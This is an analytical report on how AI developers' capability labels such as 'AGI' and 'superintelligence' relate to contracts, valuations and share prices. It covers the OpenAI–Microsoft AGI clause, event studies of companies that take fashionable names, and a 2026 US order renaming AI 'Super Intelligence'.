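Anthropic reached a higher valuation than OpenAI while its chief executive was disparaging one of the two best-known capability labels, which suggests that a high valuation does not require using either. But Anthropic also made bold claims about capability, so its success is weak evidence of what such claims are worth in general.

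### Hiring

Meta's new laboratory needed researchers quickly, and they were expensive. In June 2025 Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told his staff that Altman was exaggerating, and that only a few senior people could expect such sums, which would not all be paid up front. The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years.

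These offers show how badly Meta wanted the people, but they are weak evidence of whether the name helped to recruit them. If "superintelligence" had been a strong attraction in itself, Meta might have offered them less. The name could still have been necessary, since a researcher who wants to build the most capable AI possible may not consider a laboratory that seems to exist to support advertising. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left it for Meta that summer. Both employers had the word in their names, so he must have moved for some other reason.

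Suleyman also uses his essay to recruit. It announces the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he wants to be the best place in the world to research and build AI, mentions a working cluster of new Nvidia chips, and ends by inviting applications. The chips may well matter more to applicants than the word "superintelligence", since a laboratory with that name but no chips to train models on would struggle to recruit.

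### Escaping a word, or staying ahead of it

Labels lose their appeal when companies attach them to disappointing products. Siegler suggests that IBM began to degrade the term "AI" by overselling Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and then failed to fix healthcare. People in the field turned to narrower names such as "machine learning" and "deep learning", and later needed "AGI" to express the larger ambition that "AI" once had. By 2025 "AGI" was losing its appeal in the same way and had also become frightening. *Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI* points to hunger strikes and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argues that less loaded terms are easier to market.

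Public fear of AI better explains why developers add "humanist" or "personal" than why they choose the word "superintelligence". Bostrom's book made superintelligence famous as a possible cause of human extinction, so a company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to replace "AGI" with that word.

Developers seem to choose the label "superintelligence" because it keeps their goal ahead of what they have achieved. Tech Policy Press quotes Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI, as saying at a press conference with President Trump in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was "not the goal", because superintelligence would follow.

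Developers have a financial reason to move to a higher goal. In the earlier example, about four fifths of a developer's value came from a superintelligence that did not exist yet, and investors could imagine it earning almost anything. Once a developer announces that it has reached AGI, investors can look at its accounts. If the company is still losing money, AGI was worth less than they had supposed. A higher goal puts the expected profits back in the future. Developers need not be cynical to do this, because people who make fast progress do set themselves harder goals.

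In late 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it had changed the world surprisingly little, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* (2026). The remark was what economists call cheap talk, because making it cost him nothing. A formal declaration under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have gone to a panel of experts and put a large stream of payments at stake. In February 2026 the companies' joint statement still left it to that process to determine whether AGI had been achieved.

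### The Microsoft clause

The contract dates from July 2019, when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it agreed to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Anything that counted as AGI would stay with OpenAI. Reuters supposes that Microsoft found this easy to concede in 2019, when AGI seemed remote.

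OpenAI's announcement described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, used a different definition. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes that definition, which is almost identical to the economic one in OpenAI's charter. A system might meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, one that did most office and factory jobs slightly better than the average worker would meet the contract's definition without being a world expert in anything.

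A later agreement, in 2023, added the $100 billion profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's report that this was roughly the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. The figure therefore came from a cap on investors' returns, not from an estimate of what a machine as able as a person would earn.

Evidence from the Musk trial supports this reading. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, so most of the $100 billion would have gone to Microsoft. California Insider reports that the target was also due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, which would double it in under four years. If the AGI threshold rose with Microsoft's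 target, it too would have increased by at least 20% a year, however good the models became.

The profit test protected Microsoft if OpenAI declared AGI before Microsoft had made its money. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. But the test relied on a forecast of what systems were *capable* of earning, which is easy to dispute. It also seems to conflict with the report in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. The phrase "sufficient AGI" in the Wired account suggests that OpenAI could perhaps declare AGI by itself, but that some of the consequences would be delayed until the profits came.

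By the summer of 2025, Microsoft was reportedly pressing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from talks. It was in a strong bargaining position. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional company and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not do so by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (2025).

OpenAI (2025) announced the compromise with Microsoft on October 28. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products, including any built after AGI, until 2032. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights would last until AGI. OpenAI did not name the panel's members or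 publish a test for them to apply.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on February 27, 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Under revised terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

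| Date | Who decides whether AGI exists | What AGI would end for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | Its license, which covered only earlier technology |
| 2023 (reported) | OpenAI, with a profit test of about $100 billion | Access to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Its revenue share, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as payments are concerned | Nothing that the companies have announced |

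Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) interprets the wording about technology progress the same way. This is probably right about the payments, but Microsoft did not mention the research methods in April, so the panel may still have a small role.

A few weeks before Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their AGI clause, Reuters compared it with *catastrophe bonds*, through which insurers pay outside investors to take on the risk of a hurricane or an earthquake. Early versions had vague triggers, and one 2008 hurricane led to five years of litigation. Newer bonds use specific triggers, such as wind speed at a named location. Buyers of biotech companies similarly promise extra payments if regulators approve a drug by a certain date. Microsoft and OpenAI went further by choosing a date and a cap, which involve no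 trigger at all. They preferred these terms to ones that depended on the word "AGI", even though they knew more about OpenAI's models than almost any outside investor could.

### Who gains from saying it

OpenAI sends Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have kept that money once AGI was verified, which gave it a reason to declare AGI sooner. Keeping the money became more valuable as OpenAI grew and prepared to sell shares to the public, because investors would pay for the years of extra income ahead.

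Microsoft had the opposite interest, though its 27% stake in OpenAI weakened that interest. If Microsoft lost $2 billion in payments and OpenAI kept them, Microsoft's share of the gain would be $540 million, leaving it about $1.5 billion worse off. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed a very demanding test instead, that the world economy grow by 10% a year. He also told investors that AGI as the contract defined it would not arrive soon. These may be his honest opinions, but they also served Microsoft's interests under the contract.

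OpenAI also had reasons to delay declaring AGI. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and a declaration that the panel rejected would have been embarrassing just before an IPO. OpenAI was best off being able to choose when to declare AGI, and a precise public standard would have threatened that.

This helps to explain a dispute inside OpenAI that Wired reported in 2025 and Goldman summarized. Employees debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare that it had achieved AGI. If OpenAI had published a scale and placed its newest model in the middle, Microsoft could have cited the paper to dispute a later declaration. For investors, this is a drawback of the contract clause, since it gave the people best placed to measure capability a reason to keep their measurements vague. The reports show that people inside the company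 thought the contract might matter, but not that it determined what happened to the paper.

The contract may also have influenced Microsoft's own choice of label. The October 2025 terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, which implies that it had not been free to do so before. Nine days later, Suleyman published an essay announcing his superintelligence team. In it he rejected "narratives about a race to AGI", even though by his own definitions a system would have to reach AGI before it could reach superintelligence.

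### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and The Information reported that part of the money could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, confirms the IPO condition. Of the total, $15 billion was due in March, and the other $35 billion would fall due when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares, whichever came first. Amazon could also buy the shares earlier.

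The AGI half of Amazon's funding condition for OpenAI remains unconfirmed because Amazon redacted the milestones in the contract, *Equity Commitment* (2026), including the definition of a "Mandatory Funding Event". Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not doing new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But his statement does not quite rule out a payment that falls due when OpenAI reaches AGI, because he was describing deals that end at that point.

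Amazon's later share purchases give a better clue. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon bought $13.7 billion of the shares in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for the purchases. But the contract required Amazon to buy *all* the remaining shares within five business days of being notified of a milestone. The first purchase was well under half of them, so it looks voluntary, unless regulators had approved only part of the full purchase, for which the contract made an exception. The second purchase could have been voluntary or compulsory.

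Amazon had a financial motive to buy early, regardless of what OpenAI's models could do. The contract fixed the price at about $687.69 a share, from a round that valued OpenAI at $840 billion including the new money. By September, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of well over $1 trillion, so Amazon could buy shares for less than the price OpenAI was seeking.

An AGI trigger, if there was one, would therefore have mattered most if OpenAI's share price had fallen. If the shares had dropped to $500 and OpenAI had then met the milestone, Amazon would have had to pay $687.69 for each. OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to say it had reached AGI, and Amazon to disagree. The incentives would have been the same as in OpenAI's dispute with Microsoft, except that the new money would have flowed in the opposite direction.

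### Two readings of the retreat

Many executives turned against the term "AGI" in 2025. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Tegmark said it was smarter for companies to "just talk about AGI in private with their investors".

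Others agreed with the executives about the word. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that people define AGI so differently that the difficulty of the problem "varies by factors of a trillion". Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did no harm when AGI was far off, because the term only had to indicate a general direction. It became a nuisance as AI advanced and people needed to know which of those ideas had been achieved. Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, called the change "very healthy" and told Goldman that markets reward execution over stories about "someday superintelligence".

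Altman had called the term sloppy seven months before GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, so that disappointment can't have started the change. Goldman attributes much of the change to it, and it probably made it easier for others to back away from the term.

Tegmark's explanation that Altman was trying to confine the subject to private meetings fits poorly with Altman's later public statements. Within about six months of the interview, Altman had told a podcast that OpenAI had built AGI and told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing". A narrower claim, that vagueness is convenient, is more plausible, because a regulator cannot easily write a rule about a threshold that nobody will define.

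Executives were right to complain that "AGI" is vague, and the April 2026 contract suggests that OpenAI and Microsoft meant it when their own money was involved. But that complaint does not explain why most executives switched to "superintelligence", which is vaguer and sounds more impressive. The switch is hard to explain except as marketing, because executives who wanted precision could have named tasks, test scores or dates, as Amodei partly did.

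## What happens to a share price when a company takes a fashionable name

Companies that change only their names come closest to isolating the effect of a label, and some have done so in several booms. Around 1960, when US investors wanted anything that sounded like electronics, American Music Guild, which sold record players door to door, renamed itself Space-Tone and went public. Its shares rose sevenfold in a few weeks, according to the economist Burton Malkiel, whom the fund manager Owen Lamont quotes in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*.

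### How an event study works

An *event study* separates a share's response to an announcement from the movements of the wider market. The researcher starts with a period before the announcement and estimates how the share normally moves with the market. Hui and Tan (2022), in *Valuation Effect of Corporate Name Change in Chinese Technology Stocks*, used the trading days from 120 to 16 days before each announcement. The estimate consists of two numbers. Beta (β) is how many percent the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and alpha (α) is how much it usually drifts in a day when the market stands still. They give the return to expect on any later day:

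expected R = α + β × market return

The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding up the abnormal returns for the days around the announcement gives the *cumulative abnormal return*, or CAR:

CAR = sum of (R − expected R)

Suppose a share has an alpha of 0.1% and a beta of 1.5, and the company announces a new name on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
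|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.0% | +1.6% | +5.0% | +3.4% |
| 0 | +2.0% | +3.1% | +30.0% | +26.9% |
| +1 | −1.0% | −1.4% | −4.0% | −2.6% |
| Total | | | | +27.7% |

The CAR is 27.7%. The new name may not have caused all of it, since the company might have reported good sales on the same day. Researchers therefore average the result over many companies, so that unrelated good and bad news largely cancels out. Some also simplify the calculation by subtracting the market's return from the company's, which assumes an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1.

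Adding up daily returns can overstate the return on a very volatile share. A share that doubles one day and halves the next is back where it started, but its returns of +100% and −50% add up to a gain of 50%. Many companies that adopt fashionable names have very volatile shares, so the very large CARs below probably overstate what a shareholder would have earned.

An ordinary name change has very little effect on a company's share price. *How Much Is Blockchain Related News Worth?* (Ji and Jiang, 2023) cites two older studies of companies that changed their names for various reasons. One found an average abnormal return of 0.4% over two days and the other found 1.62% over 21 days, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

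### Internet names

The best-known study of fashionable names is *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau. They examined 95 US companies that took internet names such as "something.com" between June 1998 and July 1999. The companies' cumulative abnormal return, which is the return above what would normally be expected, averaged 74% over the ten days around the announcement. They beat companies that took other kinds of names in the same period by 64% over five days and 72% over eleven, according to a summary in *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues.

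The effect did not depend on how much business a company did on the internet. Rau writes in *Name Changes* that a "mere association with the Internet" seemed to be enough. This is the study's most telling result, because a new name can also carry real news about a company's plans. If investors had been responding to such news, they should have reacted strongly to companies moving onto the internet and hardly at all to those that had been there for years. They reacted similarly to both, which suggests they were responding to the name itself. However, some of the established internet companies were so obscure that many investors may have learned what they did from the new name. Lamont notes that almost all of the 95 companies traded over the counter instead of on a major exchange.

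Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau called the increase in value permanent because the shares did not fall back in the period they studied. Brown (2026), in *A rose ai by any other name*, adds that the companies kept their gains until technology shares collapsed. That collapse began in 2000, so the gains lasted a year or two at most.

After the crash, many companies removed ".com" from their names, and investors rewarded that too. In a 2005 follow-up, Cooper, Rau and three colleagues found that these companies had a CAR of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. That period is six times as long as in the first study, which leaves more time for other news to affect the price, and a company that renames itself after a crash probably expects to survive. Still, the result counts against the idea that an internet name told investors something lasting about a company's prospects. Investors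 seem to have paid for whatever was in fashion, and internet companies were out of fashion by 2001.

Mutual funds are a useful comparison because they have a portfolio rather than products or customers of the usual kind. In another 2005 paper, Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Rau studied funds that changed their names to match an investment style that was doing well or to escape one that was doing badly. Rau reports that investors put in about 30% more money than expected over the following year, although the funds performed no better than before. A new name could not raise a fund's share price, which follows the value of what the fund owns, but it brought in money on which fund managers earn fees.

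### Blockchain names

When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, companies began to put "blockchain" in their names, after the shared digital ledger that bitcoin runs on. In the largest study described here, Akyildirim and colleagues collected 82 name changes in 13 countries between December 2015 and June 2019, of which 31 had a blockchain or cryptocurrency theme. They left out companies worth less than $50 million and shares that often went hours without a trade, so the companies in their sample were generally larger and more actively traded than those in the internet study. In most of the blockchain cases, they could find no change in the company apart from its branding.

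On the day after the announcement, the companies with blockchain names were 32.06% ahead of their home markets, and the other renamed companies were 5.50% ahead. In 2017, the height of the boom, the average for blockchain names was 52.58%. The premium for blockchain names fell to 4.99% after 20 trading days and 3.49% after 30, and was 0.78% over six months.

In Akyildirim and colleagues' follow-up test, no company still had a statistically significant premium after a quarter, so they overstate the premium when they call it "persistent". Over the longest period they examined, only 29% of the companies with blockchain names were ahead, compared with 45% of the others. The renamed companies also became less profitable after the change. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) found a slower decline, in which abnormal returns stayed positive for two months and turned negative five months after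 the change. In these studies, the gain was large at first, but no gain that would matter to a shareholder lasted half a year.

Ji and Jiang tried to separate the effect of a company's name on its share price from the effect of its business. They studied 23 US-listed companies that had announced blockchain plans, blockchain names or both, and found an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of 80.96% over two days. They then divided the companies by whether they had changed their names and whether they had done any blockchain work before. They do not state the group sizes, but only one division of the 23 companies fits the averages they report.

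| | Kept its name | Changed its name |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier blockchain business | 106% (8 companies) | 80% (2 companies) |
| Some earlier blockchain business | 47% (12 companies) | 286% (1 company) |

Ji and Jiang conclude that a name change by itself made a significant difference, since the three companies that changed their names gained 148% on average and the rest gained 71%. But one of the three accounts for nearly all of that difference, and the other two gained 80% on average. An enthusiastic press release seems to have worked about as well as a new name. Eastman Kodak, the photography company, kept its name when it announced a "KodakCoin" in January 2018, and its share price still rose from $3.10 to $12.75 in less than a day, according to Akyildirim and colleagues.

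The 23 companies had also gained 43% more than the market in the 14 trading days before their announcements. Some of that gain may have come from insiders buying early. The gain also fits the catering theory, in which managers adopt whatever investors are already paying for.

The most notorious of these companies was Long Island Iced Tea, whose shares jumped by almost 300% in December 2017 when it renamed itself Long Blockchain. The company kept making drinks and later lost its stock exchange listing.

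### AI names since 2023

Lamont, who manages money at Acadian Asset Management and used to teach finance, counted companies on major US exchanges that had taken AI-themed names. By April 2026 he had found 33: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in early 2026. He listed eleven of the earlier ones, including The NFT Gaming Co, which became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse, which became Global Mofy AI. As far as he knew, none of the eleven companies' share prices had risen dramatically. Several had already named themselves after a previous fashion, which suggests that investors may have learned to discount such name changes.

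Lamont's description of the eleven was a quick impression, not an event study, and at least one of them seems to contradict it. Qualigen Therapeutics, a small cancer-drug company at risk of losing its Nasdaq listing, became AIxCrypto Holdings in November 2025. Its share price doubled at first, according to GMT8 Press' *As soon as a name change, will it take off?*, but by May 2026 it was more than 30% below its level before the change. The company also changed its business. Its announcement, carried by Santelog (2025), described a move from biotechnology to a "decentralized artificial intelligence technology platform".

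The jumps that made headlines came in a single week of April 2026. On April 15 Allbirds, a wool sneaker maker once valued at more than $4 billion, announced that it would become NewBird AI and rent out AI chips. Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026) reports that the company had been days away from closing permanently. Footwear Magazine's *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day After Rebranding Itself as NewBird AI* (2026) reports that its shares rose from $2.49 to $16.99 in one session. At one point during the day they were up 872%. The next day a social media company called Myseum added ".AI" to its name, and its shares closed 129% higher. Lamont puts Myseum's annual revenue at $550 (the figure is not in thousands or millions).

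Allbirds announced new financing along with its new name. It had sold its shoe brand for $39 million in March, and an unnamed investor had now agreed to provide $50 million of convertible financing, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The money depended on a shareholder vote planned for May 18, as Quartz (2026) reports. A company that had been about to close now had some prospect of carrying on. That was worth something to its shareholders, but it is hard to see how it was worth the $127 million that the company's market value gained in a day. Even if the $50 million had been a gift, it would explain less than 40% of the rise, and Allbirds had no experience of running data centers or buying the chips, as Fortune (2026) points out.

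Other circumstances help explain the size of the jump. Allbirds had a market value of only about $21 million the day before, according to Footwear Magazine, so it took little buying to multiply the price. Investors were also putting money into AI infrastructure, and Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, said in Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026) that Allbirds was probably hoping to attract some of it. Finally, Allbirds was a household name, which Gaxos.ai was not. Lamont thinks this fame mattered, which fits the finding that individual investors buy shares that catch their attention.

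GMT8 Press reports that by May, Allbirds shares were 63% below their high. That is roughly $9 if the high was the peak during trading on April 15, or just over $6 if it was that day's closing price. Someone who bought at that close would have lost about half their money or more. Shares held since the day before would still have been worth at least two and a half times their value then.

A larger sample suggests a similar partial reversal. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* (2026) reports that the Financial Times counted at least 27 US-listed companies that had rebranded around AI since 2023. At their peaks they had gained a combined $8.7 billion, or 106%, but they had since lost more than half of that gain, and seven were worth less than before they rebranded. Peak figures exaggerate the gains, because any volatile share will at some point trade well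 above its starting price, whatever the company's name. The total also isn't adjusted for how AI shares in general performed over the same period, as it would be in an event study.

Some of these companies did have a business to go with the name. Interactive Brokers' *AI Rebrands* (2026) describes the move into AI data centers by Cipher Digital, a former cryptocurrency miner, as more convincing. An investor who dismissed every company that moved from a fashionable business to a more fashionable one would also have missed CoreWeave, one of the largest companies renting out AI chips. It began as a cryptocurrency miner in 2017, according to Kitco's *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026).

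GMT8 Press reports that the shares of 870 companies that changed their names fell by an average of 18% over the following year, but it does not identify who did the analysis, so the figure can't be traced further. The sample covers companies that had changed their names for *any* reason since 2017, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of an AI name. GMT8 Press adds that the median share fell by 2% in the first month and that about two thirds of the companies eventually underperformed, without specifying what they underperformed. Most individual shares lag behind a market index over long periods anyway, because a few very successful companies pull the index up. Companies also often change their names because they are already in trouble. Without a comparison group of equally troubled companies that kept their names, the 18% fall is weak evidence about the effect of labels.

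### The name or the new business

Most of these companies announced a new plan along with the new name, so the plan may have moved the price. To deal with this, Hui and Tan began with 196 name changes by Chinese technology companies between 2014 and 2018 and excluded most of them. They kept only 33, after removing those that regulators had required and those made within five days of another important company announcement, such as a merger or earnings.

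Seven of the 33 had taken names containing a fashionable investment theme, and these gained 6.6% more than expected from five days before the announcement to five days after it, compared with 0.3% for the other 26. That is substantial, but less than a tenth of the effect of internet names in the United States. Mainland Chinese exchanges stopped most shares from moving more than 10% in a day during those years, which would have limited extreme jumps like Allbirds'. Even so, the result suggests that much of the effect in the looser studies came from other news or from a few shares with extreme price moves.

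Hui and Tan also compared companies that were changing their business with companies that were changing only their names. Over the same eleven days, the first group gained 1.3% and the second 1.8%. After adjusting for size, age and past performance, however, they concluded that companies changing their business earned a higher return around the announcement day. The sample of 33 companies is very small for a calculation with seven explanatory variables.

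The clearest evidence comes from companies whose existing names became fashionable. When quantum computing became popular with investors in late 2024, Lamont observed huge rises in the shares of several companies that had "quantum" in their names but no involvement in quantum computing. Shares in Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery maker based in New Jersey, rose 24% in January 2026 during a burst of news about the island of Greenland. Neither its name nor its business had changed, so investors (or their trading software) must have been responding to the word. Something similar happened on a larger scale during the 2007 boom in Chinese shares. Bae and Wang, cited by Ji and Jiang, found that Chinese companies listed in the United States did better if they had "China" in their names, and attributed the difference to investors' attention.

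### From a sneaker company to a trillion-dollar developer

A word can therefore move a share price, at least for a while. It is much less certain that a word could do the same for Anthropic or OpenAI, because moving a tiny company's share price takes very little money. The $127 million that Allbirds gained is about 0.006% of Anthropic's market value of nearly $2.2 trillion in early December 2026. A 582% rise would add almost $13 trillion to Anthropic's value. Many professional investors also study a company of that size, and those who think its shares are too expensive can usually borrow some and sell them, which pushes the price back down. Shares in very small companies are often unavailable to borrow. Akyildirim and colleagues did find large effects after excluding companies worth less than $50 million, but Anthropic is worth about 44,000 times that minimum.

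The studies also measure what happens when a company joins a fashionable category from outside, as a sneaker company does when it takes an AI name. Anthropic and OpenAI already belong to that category, so a developer that replaces "AGI" with "superintelligence" is choosing a stronger word within it. None of these studies estimates what that change is worth. Names such as SpaceXSI, which followed the federal order of September 2026, are closer to this kind of change.

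Event studies are also less reliable for very large companies. They subtract the market's overall movement from a share's return, but the biggest AI companies make up a good part of the market. If talk of superintelligence raised the price of every AI share by 10% at once, an event study would attribute much of that rise to the market instead of the label. An effect on one company could be just as hard to detect. The 0.78% premium that blockchain names had over six months would be worth about $17 billion to Anthropic, but no statistical method could detect a 0.78% effect from a single announcement when the shares are as volatile as Anthropic's.

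Lamont thinks the small companies still provide a clue about the large ones. In 1999 the network equipment maker Cisco had real products and large revenue, but it was overpriced because investors were overvaluing everything connected with the internet. The strange behavior of tiny internet shares showed what investors favored. Lamont gives this clue only a little weight for Nvidia, and in April 2026 he doubted that the market as a whole was in a bubble, mainly because companies had not begun to issue unusual amounts of new shares, as they tend to do when prices are too high. SpaceX went public two months later, and Anthropic followed in November with the largest IPO ever.

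If a share price rises for two months and then falls back, existing shareholders gain only if they sell before it falls, but a company that issues shares during those two months keeps the extra cash. If a label had raised the price of Anthropic's IPO by only 5%, it would have accounted for nearly $4 billion of the $81.3 billion that the company raised.

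## The US government's switch from AI to Super Intelligence in 2026

In the fall of 2026, President Trump pressed companies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Several of the largest did so within about a month, without changing their products. No other episode at companies this large comes as close to a change in the capability label alone. It is still a seriously flawed test of what the label is worth, because the companies had political reasons to change their wording and several used the new term the same week they reported profits.

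### From a speech to an executive order

Trump proposed the change in his speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22. According to 문 (Moon, 2026), in *“AI 대신 SI”…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, he complained that the term "AI" made the technology sound fake and hoped the whole world would adopt "Super Intelligence", or SI. AI researchers already used the phrase as a technical term, as Croxton explained in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. In *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Stanciuc (2026) found no other consultation cited in the order that followed.

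The president signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29. It binds federal agencies but not private companies. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording until amended.

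Trump's stated reason was that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence". This is historically doubtful, because the 1955 Dartmouth proposal already envisioned machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence.

Under the order, SI has the meaning that the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already gives AI. It covers any machine-based system that works toward goals set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. A government report could now correctly use "Super Intelligence" to describe a spam filter or a program that recommends films or flags suspicious card payments. Unlike Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, the federal one sets no minimum level of ability.

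Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new legal definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the current definition of AI. Kratsios had to submit a draft but not publish it, and none seems to have become public by early December. Wiley expects any proposal to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, in which he praised SI's potential for growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international bodies that might constrain it. Those themes could shape a law on research funding, but they would not help an investor decide which systems are superintelligent.

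On the day of the order, six technology leaders signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence": Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stanciuc describes their signatures as part of the order itself. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the accord as a separate document, which is more likely, since companies do not sign executive orders. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the same event the vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That preference gave the executives a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

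### From SpaceXSI to "the enemy"

Early on Sunday, October 4, Musk wrote on X, "No more AI," then "SI," then "It's better." When a user asked whether SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, would become SpaceXSI, he replied that it would. Lange (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*, notes that Musk gave no date and did not say whether he meant a legal change or only new branding. The division was called xAI when SpaceX bought it in February and became SpaceXAI in July.

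The same day, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Another member, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over mergers and misleading advertising.

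On October 8 Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Within hours Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, announced that the company's AIForce would become SIForce, according to InternetUA's *Керівники технокомпаній підтримали пропозицію Трампа називати ШІ «суперінтелектом»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge. Two days later Satya Nadella of Microsoft repeatedly used "superintelligence" in a post calling for an "emergency brake" on the technology.

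The campaign was still going in late November. On November 28 Trump (2026) complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal never used SI, adding, "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" A minute later, in a post aimed at the Fox News host Shannon Bream, he wrote that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the term mandatory. The SEC regulates the US stock market and has little or no power over Bream, who continued to say "AI" on air the next day.

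The SEC has more power over listed companies. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* (2026) relays two methods that Bloomberg thought possible. The agency could define the terms and then argue that a company using other words was misleading people, or it could open inquiries into companies that kept the old words in their filings. Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026), citing The Hill, notes that a formal rule would require public comment and could be challenged in court.

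By December 3, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, had published a statement titled "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The executive order already required the agency to use the new term, so the title is weak evidence that the SEC will require companies to use it. If it did, investors would learn nothing about a company from the label "SI", because every company would have to use it.

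### Who changed their words, and where

The first quarterly results after the order came in the second half of October. On Tesla's *earnings call*, in which executives present results and take questions from analysts, Musk said the company's humanoid robot was not yet really using any advanced "AI or SI". Zuckerberg told Meta's investors the same day that the company aimed to bring personalized SI to everyone, much as he had promised "personal superintelligence" in 2025. SpaceX replaced the term "AI" with "SI" in its quarterly report.

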